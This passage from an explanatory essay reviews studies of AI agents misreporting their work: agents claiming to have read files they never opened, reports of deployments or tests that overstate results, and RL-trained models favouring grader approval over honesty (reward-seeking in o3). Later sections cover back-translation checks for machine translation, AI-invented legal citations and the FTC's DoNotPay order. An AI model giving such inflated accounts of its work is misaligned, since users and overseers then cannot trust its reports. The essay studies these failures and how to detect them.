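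These figures limit how much a user can trust an agent's claim of a complete review. Even if all 366 runs that opened every file also claimed a complete review, 409 of the 775 claims would be false. A user could be 32% confident that the agent had opened every file before reading its report, and at most 47% confident after reading a claim that it had.

Unread files mattered because they often contained the defects. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% of the others. However, part of the difference between 58.2% and 32.4% may come from the tasks, because the figures pool all five and some defects were harder to find than others. This probably also helps explain why the runs with admissions missed the most, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally hard to detect. Even when a review is poor, an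 honest report lets the user know that somebody still has to read the other files.

Opening a file did not guarantee that the agent checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. It also said in its reports that every step had a justification, although one step, the faulty one, had none. The researchers suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model reconstructed a familiar argument instead of reading the one it was given. A non-expert could have caught the false claim about justifications, because noticing that one is missing requires no mathematics.

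### How far to trust the 80%

A programmer looking for security holes might sensibly search for the code that handles payments and skip the rest, and so might an agent. This is a reasonable objection to counting omissions as misleading, though the agents had been asked to explain what they covered. It doesn't excuse overclaims, which were counted only when an agent claimed to have read files it had never opened. Readers who fully accept the objection can use the rate for overclaims alone, which was 52.8% of incomplete reviews.

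The choice matters a great deal for some models:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Omissions | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 seldom claimed to have read everything, but it usually didn't mention that it hadn't. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59%, and all of them were overclaims. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest rate, at 96%.

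A file counted as read if the agent had read just one line of it, and this lenient measure makes the agents look better than they were. An agent could read one line of each file, claim to have read them all carefully, and not be labeled as overclaiming. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and spread the evidence for defects across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models score worse. Agents probably skip files less often in small everyday jobs, so two thirds is probably too high an estimate of how many reviews are incomplete in general.

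Making agents more thorough helped, but it did not make their reports on incomplete reviews more honest. A separate experiment with six models compared 600 runs in which agents had to hand parts of the review to helper agents with 600 in which they were forbidden to. Requiring helpers cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users would still have been better off with helpers, because misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

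### Reports from real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports that agents gave developers during ordinary work. The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from public software projects whose developers agreed to log them. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't fully support it. This definition is broader than that of an overclaim, which the records must contradict.

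A random sample of 500 sessions yielded 435 usable work reports, at most one per session. One researcher compared each report with the log of the work that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

This does not mean that 37% of the work was bad, because some false claims were harmless, such as a miscount that did not affect the agent's conclusion. The researchers also could not settle every claim from the records, so some reports that look clean may contain unfaithful claims.

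To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different sample. They collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. A claim could belong to more than one category:

| What was wrong | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| The agent overstated what it had achieved | 69.3% |
| It misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check | 13.3% |
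| It gave an unsupported cause or a wrong technical rule | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% |

Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the old version, which was still running. Another agent tested a plug-in using a stand-in for the larger program it runs in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it.

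Reports like these are hard to doubt because the log does contain a passing test or a successful health check. The mistake is claiming more than that result supports. A shop owner might read that the agent had tested the reminder emails, when it had tested only whether the app could compose one. Any problem with sending them would appear only when customers were due a reminder.

Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged such a claim, putting the case right took an average of 4.3 further turns by the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times include waiting for the agent but leave out the time between its answer and the user's next message, so they are a poor measure of the user's effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared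 with 18% of messages in other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction could be with the broken software rather than the report.

The sample of 339 claims includes only those that a user was able to challenge, a limitation that matters for non-experts. Sometimes a challenge takes no special skill. One user saw the number of pending tasks jump from 6 to 14 and asked why, and the agent found that it had added four tasks, not eight. Another agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project. The developer noticed because the page for the original request still showed conflicts, but a shop owner would probably not have known to look there.

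The sample leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, so reports to non-experts could contain a different mix of errors. The 12-minute figure also covers only problems that somebody caught. Someone who can't challenge a false report doesn't spend that time, but the fault remains. The 37.24% figure doesn't depend on recipients noticing errors, because the researchers checked those reports themselves, though the recipients were still developers.

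### Checking the report against the log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had checked by hand. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
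|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Claims without an alarm that were faithful | 96.7% | 90.2% |

The figures imply that about four in five of the claims were faithful to begin with. A claim that passed FaithDetector was therefore much more likely to be faithful than an unchecked one, so passing FaithDetector is a far better sign than an agent's passing tests. Even the simple question helped, and a non-expert can ask it too if the agent's software lets them give the full log to another model.

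An AI system may do better here than the reviewers in BOBA-Bench, because it only has to compare a report with a record, while they had to judge whether code was right. But the owner can't learn from this comparison whether the app works. If an agent truthfully reports that it made one test booking and the booking appeared, FaithDetector should raise no alarm, even though the app may still double-book the Saturday slot.

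The detector may also be less accurate than it looks, because Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations may share its errors. It raises some needless alarms too. In one case, an agent said that an installation had created a file, and the detector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although that installation normally creates it.

### What frequent users complain about

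False reports also appear in what people write about agents online. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) starts with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or running AI models. The researchers used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a job in ways the user had not expected. It identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

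In 17.3% of these failures, the agent had misrepresented something, such as the tools it had or the state of the user's files. Most often, in 10.3% of all failures, it had given a false account of its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all.

These are shares of complaints, so they can't show how often agents give false reports. People can complain only about failures they notice, and Mittal and colleagues excluded complaints that were only about an agent being unable to do a task.

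The researchers also surveyed 73 people who used agents often, almost half of them software engineers. Asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Each participant then read short scenarios covering five of 23 types of failure, and every type had happened to at least one participant. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

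Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 types, they tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). False accounts of an agent's actions were among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, each rated by only 14 to 17 people, and the study did not test whether anyone could detect the failures.

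Participants who described how they dealt with misrepresentation tended to mention checking the agent's work by hand. One routinely reviewed the exact code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary, but a non-expert may not be able to check the work this way.

### Training that rewards looking successful

Smyth and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may lead agents to claim they have read files they never opened. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of finished work, the training rewards both.

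A simple calculation shows when a false claim would pay. Suppose an agent has done half of a job. An honest report earns a score of h, while a claim to have finished earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability q. The false claim earns more on average if

1 − q > h

If an honest report of half-finished work scores 0.5 and the grader catches 20% of false claims, falsely reporting that the work is done scores 0.8 on average. The grader would have to catch more than half of the false claims before the honest report scored higher. These figures are invented, but they show that a developer can encourage false reports without intending to. The developer could remove the incentive by giving graders the full log, which would raise q, or by giving more credit for honest reports of unfinished work.

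This worry predates today's agents. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using scores that reflect what people approve of. They recruited skilled people to judge a model's answers before and after this training, using questions about texts and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The training made the model better at convincing people without a matching gain in correctness.

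In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether models learn to aim for the grader's approval itself. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model aiming to please the grader behaves the same as one aiming to do what its developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

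The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

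| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the late version's behaviour far more than the early version's. The late version had also broken the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents.

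Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with preferences unrelated to honesty, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

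This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants. But it comes from unfinished versions of one model without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The experiment also did not measure overclaims in final reports to users.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and they still overclaimed in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews. The new training may have reduced overclaiming, but there is no matching figure for models without it.

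Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, which does not depend on graders being fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, the agents would never have learned the difference between finishing a job and claiming to have finished it. They would begin to overclaim only when users gave them longer and more tedious jobs. In that case, developers would need to train agents on jobs they are likely to leave unfinished, because better graders alone would not be enough.

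OverclaimBench cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers tested finished models and did not vary how the models were trained. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with graders who see the full log and others with graders who see only the final report, and then compare how often they overclaim.

Yang and colleagues warn that penalising only false claims would favour agents that leave things out, and that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it. They suggest testing a scoring method on an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work, to see whether the accurate one scores highest. They have not yet tested whether feedback from their detector makes agents more truthful, or whether more accurate reports help people make better decisions about the work.

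## A translation into a language the user cannot read

If the shop owner asks an agent to translate the cancellation policy into Somali, the owner can read the agent's final report but not the translation. A wrong translation can look as neat and complete as a correct one.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 452 people in a public museum. Those who did not know both languages often relied too much on machine translations, partly because they had no way to evaluate them.

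The risk depends heavily on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations by Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with human translations, using 148 sections from 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families going home. Professional translators graded both versions of each section without knowing which was which.

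| Language | Machine-translated sections with an error that could affect care | Human-translated sections with such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One of the listed errors turned a feeding tube that parents must check before each meal into a "test tube". Another turned the changes in sensation to expect after surgery into "changes in poetry". A parent who reads the language would notice these errors at once, but the doctor who sends the instructions might not.

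### Four kinds of help

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested what helps the sender. They analysed the decisions of 72 people in the United States who were fluent in English and knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined passing official COVID-19 guidance to a neighbour who needed it in Spanish. For each of 20 English sentences, they decided whether the Spanish translation was safe to share or needed review by someone bilingual.

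Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review. Nine of the ten bad ones contained a serious planted error, usually an altered or missing detail. Participants first decided without help and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw one of four kinds of help, the same kind throughout, and decided again:

- **Marked errors.** A program highlighted suspect words in the Spanish text, with colours for how serious each error was.
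- **A written explanation.** The language model Llama-3 70B assessed the translation in a couple of sentences.
- **Back-translation.** Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- **A question table.** Llama-3 wrote questions about the English original and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Colours showed whether the two answers matched. The researchers had developed this method in *AskQE*.

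Appropriate reliance means accepting AI work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, Ki and colleagues combined people's decisions with their confidence:

R = (1/N) Σ sᵢ cᵢ / 5

Here N is the number of decisions, cᵢ is the confidence rating for decision i, and sᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and −1 if it was wrong. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one.

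| Help | Right decisions, before | Right decisions, after | R, before | R, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Highlighting errors produced improvements small enough to be chance. The highlights were on Spanish words, and one participant called them "useless" because they didn't show what the words meant. People who received the question table made the best final decisions, but they had also made better decisions before seeing it. Back-translation raised accuracy by about as much as the question table did.

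The changes of mind show more clearly what went wrong with the explanation. Each group made 360 decisions:

| Help | Wrong decisions that people corrected | Right decisions that people abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | 52 | 36 |
| Written explanation | 69 | 48 |
| Back-translation | 68 | 26 |
| Question table | 68 | 28 |

People who read the explanation corrected as many mistakes as those who compared two English texts or two sets of answers, but they also abandoned far more correct decisions. One wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Someone who doesn't know Spanish and relies on the explanation for answers can't tell when those answers are wrong.

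However, the explanation did well if the only concern is sending out a bad translation. People held back 51% of the bad translations without help, 62% with back-translation, 68% with the explanation and 69% with the question table. But with the explanation, they also held back more of the good translations. Llama-3 is now an old model, and a current one would probably write more accurate explanations. Participants rated the explanation, the back-translation and the table equally helpful on average, so they could not have picked the best kind of help by how useful it felt.

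Even with the table, people approved 31% of the bad translations and 85% of the good ones. Their approval is less reliable when more of the translations are bad to begin with. If people judged the hospital's machine translations this well in every language, 3% of the sections they approved would be flawed in Spanish, 29% in Chinese and 81% in Somali. At that rate, the Somali instructions would not be safe to send without a translator, even after careful comparison.

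### How a round trip can mislead

Back-translation checks two translations at once, the one the user wants and the one that brings it back. Suppose the shop owner's notice contains the sentence "We trim bangs for free", meaning hair cut across the forehead. These two invented round trips show what can happen:

| | Spanish | What the Spanish means | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden error | Recortamos los estallidos gratis | We trim explosions for free | We trim bangs for free |
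| An invented error | Recortamos el flequillo gratis | We trim bangs for free | We cut the free fringe |

In the first row, the system mistakes a word about hair for one about loud noises when it translates into Spanish, then makes the opposite mistake when it translates back. The back-translation therefore looks right, and the owner puts up a notice about explosions. In the second row, the Spanish is right, but a clumsy back-translation makes it look wrong.

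Translating a text back into the user's language can make a bad translation look good or a good one look bad. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put "tit for tat" through the online translator Babelfish, which produced meaningless Portuguese but translated it back as "tit for tat." "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page."

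An error hidden by back-translation is like the discount test that passed because it shared the code's mistake. The risk is greatest when the same system translates in both directions. Ki and colleagues mostly avoided this because they planted their errors in human translations, and Google Translate had no matching mistake to cancel them. Their results may therefore be too favourable to back-translation and the question table that depends on it. Using a different system for the back-translation should help, though different systems can make the same mistake.

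### Doctors and discharge instructions

An earlier experiment used errors that the translation system itself had made, and its results were less favourable to back-translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

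After deciding without help, 35 physicians saw Google's back-translation of each sentence. The other 30 saw a program's estimate of each translation's quality, given as one of three classes ranging from "consistent with the source" to missing significant parts.

The verdict raised the physicians' reliance score, the same measure as R but multiplied by 100, from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 7.9 before and 8.6 after. But the physicians who saw back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous errors:

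| What the sentence was about | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doses of two antibiotics | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | 89% | 40% |
| Medicines for epilepsy | 97% | 80% |

The program had put two of the nine riskiest translations in its top class, so a physician who trusted it would have sent them out. The group with back-translations did better than the group with the verdict on inadequate translations but worse on adequate ones, so some of its success at catching errors may be general suspicion. One back-translation read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection", and a physician might reject a sentence like that even if the Chinese was sound.

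Which kind of help is better therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does. Holding back a good translation means waiting for a translator, while sending a mistranslated dose can injure someone, so for medicines the suspicious group made the safer mistake. For a notice about free haircuts, holding back a good translation could be the worse mistake.

### What has changed with newer systems

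Somers also compared translation systems and found that a good round trip was a poor guide to the quality of the outward translation. Older systems fell back on translating word for word, which tends to return the original words even when the outward translation makes no sense. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* later found round trips informative for neural systems, which replaced the kind Somers tested.

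In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent 200 texts through chains of four languages and back into English. Recent models told to translate faithfully mostly kept awkward wording instead of smoothing it over. Errors are therefore less likely to disappear on the way back than they were in 2005, though the researchers warn that a correct back-translation doesn't prove that the text in between was correct.

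Translation quality still varies by language. In a test that put each text through a chain of five translations, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced an acceptable result 97% of the time when the languages were widely used. When the chain included languages such as Amharic, Hausa, Quechua and Guarani, the figure was 59%, and for the next-best model it was 32%. A single translation should be acceptable more often.

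These results compare the average quality of models, but the shop owner has one notice to check. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews research in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

Even so, a round trip can show which passages to check first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. A program translated each one back and measured how much of the original wording was lost. The fifth with the greatest loss contained 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the translations in it had a major error, compared with about 3% of the rest. The researchers had filled the sample with risky passages, so the method would probably look weaker on ordinary text.

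### Evidence to compare or a verdict to trust

The two experiments with senders support the claim that people use information better when they can check it against something they understand. Without that, they can only follow the machine or ignore it. The experiments don't show that a comparison always works better than a verdict.

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 45 people. Participants heard French speech, read a machine translation in English, and could spend points to have a professional redo any sentence. Their goal was to produce a final text from which a question-answering program could get the right answer.

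Highlighting suspected errors gave the highest accuracy, 70%, compared with 65% for people without help. But it also gave the lowest average score, 38.5 points against 46.9, because people often sent back whatever the program had highlighted. A written transcript of the French raised accuracy from 60% to 71% among people with intermediate French. It did not help those with only basic French, whose accuracy was 61% with it and 64% without. These figures are rough because each subgroup had only four to seven people, but the pattern makes sense, since people need to be able to read French to use the transcript.

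Even people who can read both texts can't always judge a translation well. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a source text beside either an easy-to-read translation or one that kept more of the original. People rated the more faithful version higher when the source was a simple story, but not when it was difficult literary or philosophical prose. Short questions about particular facts may help, because the reader then knows what to compare.

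*OUVIA* (2026), by Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, put those questions to people who could read the translation. In the study, 174 English speakers recorded requests, such as describing symptoms or booking a taxi, for a Portuguese-speaking listener. The senders knew no Portuguese, yet they rated the translations between 3.7 and 4.1 out of 5 on average. A native Portuguese speaker then answered questions about each request using only the translation, and a bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation overall.

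After the senders saw these results, their average ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points in all three groups of speakers. Their new ratings correlated more strongly with the share of correct answers (0.63) than with the overall score (0.56). These ratings measure how useful senders thought a translation was, not whether they judged it correctly. But a sender who learns that a dose or pick-up time was mistranslated has something definite to act on, which a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't provide.

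The shop owner can use this method by asking a Spanish-speaking customer to read the notice and say how late they can cancel without paying. If the customer says "the day before" and the policy requires two days, the owner has found an error without knowing Spanish. When no such reader is available, the agent could supply a question table covering the times, prices and every "not" in the notice.

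### Why code and law are harder

The user can read the original text, which contains almost everything the translation should contain. Back-translation works because it puts the translation back into the language of the original, so the user can compare the two. Attanasio and colleagues note that their questions also depended on a known original, which may not be available in other settings.

An agent can translate code back into plain English, and sometimes that would be enough to reveal a mistake. An owner who asked for a discount after more than five bookings could see the mismatch if the description said "five or more". But a description saying that the app saves a booking when the customer presses the button would match the request, because the owner never specified what should happen when two customers press it in the same second. In the audit of 200 vibe-coded apps, more than half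 of the security flaws were missing protections that nobody had requested, so comparing a description with the request would not have revealed them.

The description can also hide an error, because a model that knows what the code was meant to do may describe that instead of what the code does. A model reviewing a proof did something similar when it restated a faulty step in its correct form.

Only part of a legal document has an original to check it against. Someone in a dispute with a landlord can compare a plain-English summary of the filing with their own memory and notice a wrong date or a missing payment. But they can't use their memory to check the legal argument or the court decisions it cites. The summary could match everything they told the agent even if the filing relies on a case that does not exist.

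## Court papers filed by people without a lawyer

A tenant who has an agent draft the reply to an eviction claim has to take the legal argument on trust. The draft will usually look right, with numbered paragraphs, formal wording and citations of laws or earlier court decisions to support its points. The tenant may accept it because it looks plausible, as with the notebooks that 20 professionals made with an agent.

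The landlord's lawyer and the judge can both assess a tenant's court papers. The lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes, and the judge has to rule on the argument. They provide an outside check, rather like a hidden test, but the tenant learns the result only after filing.

### What the courts noticed

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most often this is a citation to a decision that doesn't exist. The database also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

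The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It had 1,455 on 17 May, so it grew by about five cases a day, though some of the added cases may be older rulings that Charlotin added late.

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports about the same split for early June. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), lists 64 of 100 British entries as self-represented, a group that includes companies without a lawyer and lawyers acting for themselves. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases.

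These figures cover only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so they don't give a failure rate. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings that went well or whose errors passed unnoticed. If courts wrote about one in ten faulty filings by self-represented Americans, the 885 cases would imply 8,850 faulty filings. That would be about 9% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but less than 1% of a million. The 59% also doesn't show that self-represented people make mistakes more often than lawyers, because that depends on how many filings each group prepares with AI.

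A court can also suspect a problem without investigating it. In January 2026 a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained anything made up. Charlotin ran the brief through his reference checker, which found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations. A judge who can dismiss a case on other grounds, such as a missed deadline, may not need to look up every citation.

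### What happened to the people who filed them

At the end of May 2026, Charlotin listed 29 rulings from the previous ten days that involved self-represented people. The entries record these responses:

| Court's response | Rulings |
|---|---|
| Warned or admonished the person | 14 |
| No penalty recorded | 8 |
| Ordered a payment, at most $1,000 | 3 |
| Struck out all or part of a document, or treated a citation as unverified | 3 |
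| Barred the person from filing without a lawyer | 1 |

Most of these penalties look mild, but the last one, from a Florida appeal court, could keep somebody who can't afford a lawyer out of court. In one of the other cases, a person challenging Canada's immigration minister filed a memorandum setting out their legal argument, which cited six invented decisions. The Federal Court struck the whole memorandum from its record, including anything in it that was sound.

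In another case from 2026, a plaintiff asked a US court to set aside its earlier judgment and supported the request with a "Legal Analysis Report" produced by ChatGPT. The report contained invented citations and misstated the law. The court refused to consider it and denied the request.

It is often hard to tell whether someone lost a case because of the invented material. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an early example from May 2023, a self-represented man asked an appeal court in Western Australia to overturn a trial judge's decision. He also cited authorities for moving criminal proceedings to a court in another state. The judges wrote that these authorities "do not exist; they are fictitious", and that he may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. They dismissed the appeal and imposed no penalty for the citations. He would probably have lost anyway, because the judges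 also found no coherent explanation of what the trial judge had done wrong.

### Checking a citation without legal training

A citation is one of the few parts of a legal argument that a non-expert can check, because it points to something outside the document. How far the check goes depends on the kind of error:

| Error | What a person without training can do |
|---|---|
| The decision does not exist | Search for its name and number in a public archive of court decisions |
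| The decision exists but the quotation is invented | Open the decision and search for the exact words |
| The decision is real but does not support the point | Read the passage and the outcome, though judging them may take legal skill |
| A later court has overturned the decision | Search for later decisions that mention it, or ask a lawyer or law librarian |

The first two checks take minutes, and courts may find the errors they catch more easily than the others. Of the 29 rulings from May, 25 involved something invented, and only one was listed solely because a filing misrepresented a real decision. Misrepresentations may be less common, or courts may be missing more of them.

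Asking a chatbot whether its citations are real is less reliable than looking them up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had also written the copies, which contained more false citations, so they were not independent evidence that the decisions existed.

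If a cited decision turns out to be invented, the tenant also has to reconsider the sentence it supported. Vaquill reports that in December 2025 a federal court in Oregon ruled that lawyers who deleted invented cases but kept the accompanying statements of law had not corrected the problem, and called it a coverup. An agent could easily "fix" a citation in the same way, so the tenant should ask what else supports the statement and remove it if nothing does.

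Lawyers have the skill to do all of these checks, but that evidently doesn't help if nobody opens the decision. The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

### Whose advice people would act on

Before filing anything, the tenant may ask a chatbot whether they have a case. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 288 participants, on how people without legal training respond to such advice.

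The researchers wrote 18 legal questions, inspired by real ones on Reddit, about traffic, planning and property law in the UK. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three British lawyers each answered the ones in their own field. Every participant saw all 18 questions, nine with ChatGPT's answer and nine with a lawyer's. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

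| Group | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice by a small margin, and the second experiment found the same. Among people who did know, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They rated ChatGPT's advice about as highly as people who had not seen a label did.

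In the third experiment, 110 other people rated each answer on a scale from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. People did only slightly better than guessing. Given one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

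In one question, a council had rejected a homeowner's metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer answered that, unless the property is listed or in a protected area, a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

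Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether either set of answers was correct, so we can't tell from their results whether people preferred worse advice. ChatGPT's answers were shorter (124 words on average, against 170) but harder to read, and participants may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. The researchers also suggest that language models sound confident, while lawyers hedge. The study used only three lawyers, who wrote unusually brief answers, and a model that is now old. No participant had to act on the advice. Still, participants rated both kinds of advice about 7 out of 9 on average, though they had no way to check it.

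### A "robot lawyer" that nobody had tested

A company that sells legal help has less excuse than its customers for not knowing whether the help is good. DoNotPay advertised its online subscription, which once cost $36 every two months, as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company offered to write "ironclad" letters demanding money, prepare small claims and draw up contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, challenged this advertising.

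According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not tested the accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. Its website quoted a favorable comparison with human lawyers that appeared to come from the *Los Angeles Times* but came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young contributors.

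Customers had some chance of noticing that the service had little information about their cases. To sue over an assault, a customer only had to enter a short phrase describing it. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the customer wrote. The resulting letter was half a page long and contained the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. A lawyer would have asked when and where the assault happened, what injuries it caused and who saw it, but a customer who had never sued anyone might have thought the short form was just efficient.

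The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may no longer claim that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. The same rule applies to claims that the service matches professionals in other fields, including translation and computer services.

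The order binds only DoNotPay, and it restricts what the company says about its product more than the product itself. One advocacy group had asked for clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and another had asked for audits of the AI. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, saying the ban on unsupported claims was sufficient. DoNotPay can therefore comply by making more modest claims in its advertising, without testing any of its letters.

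### When the alternative is no help at all

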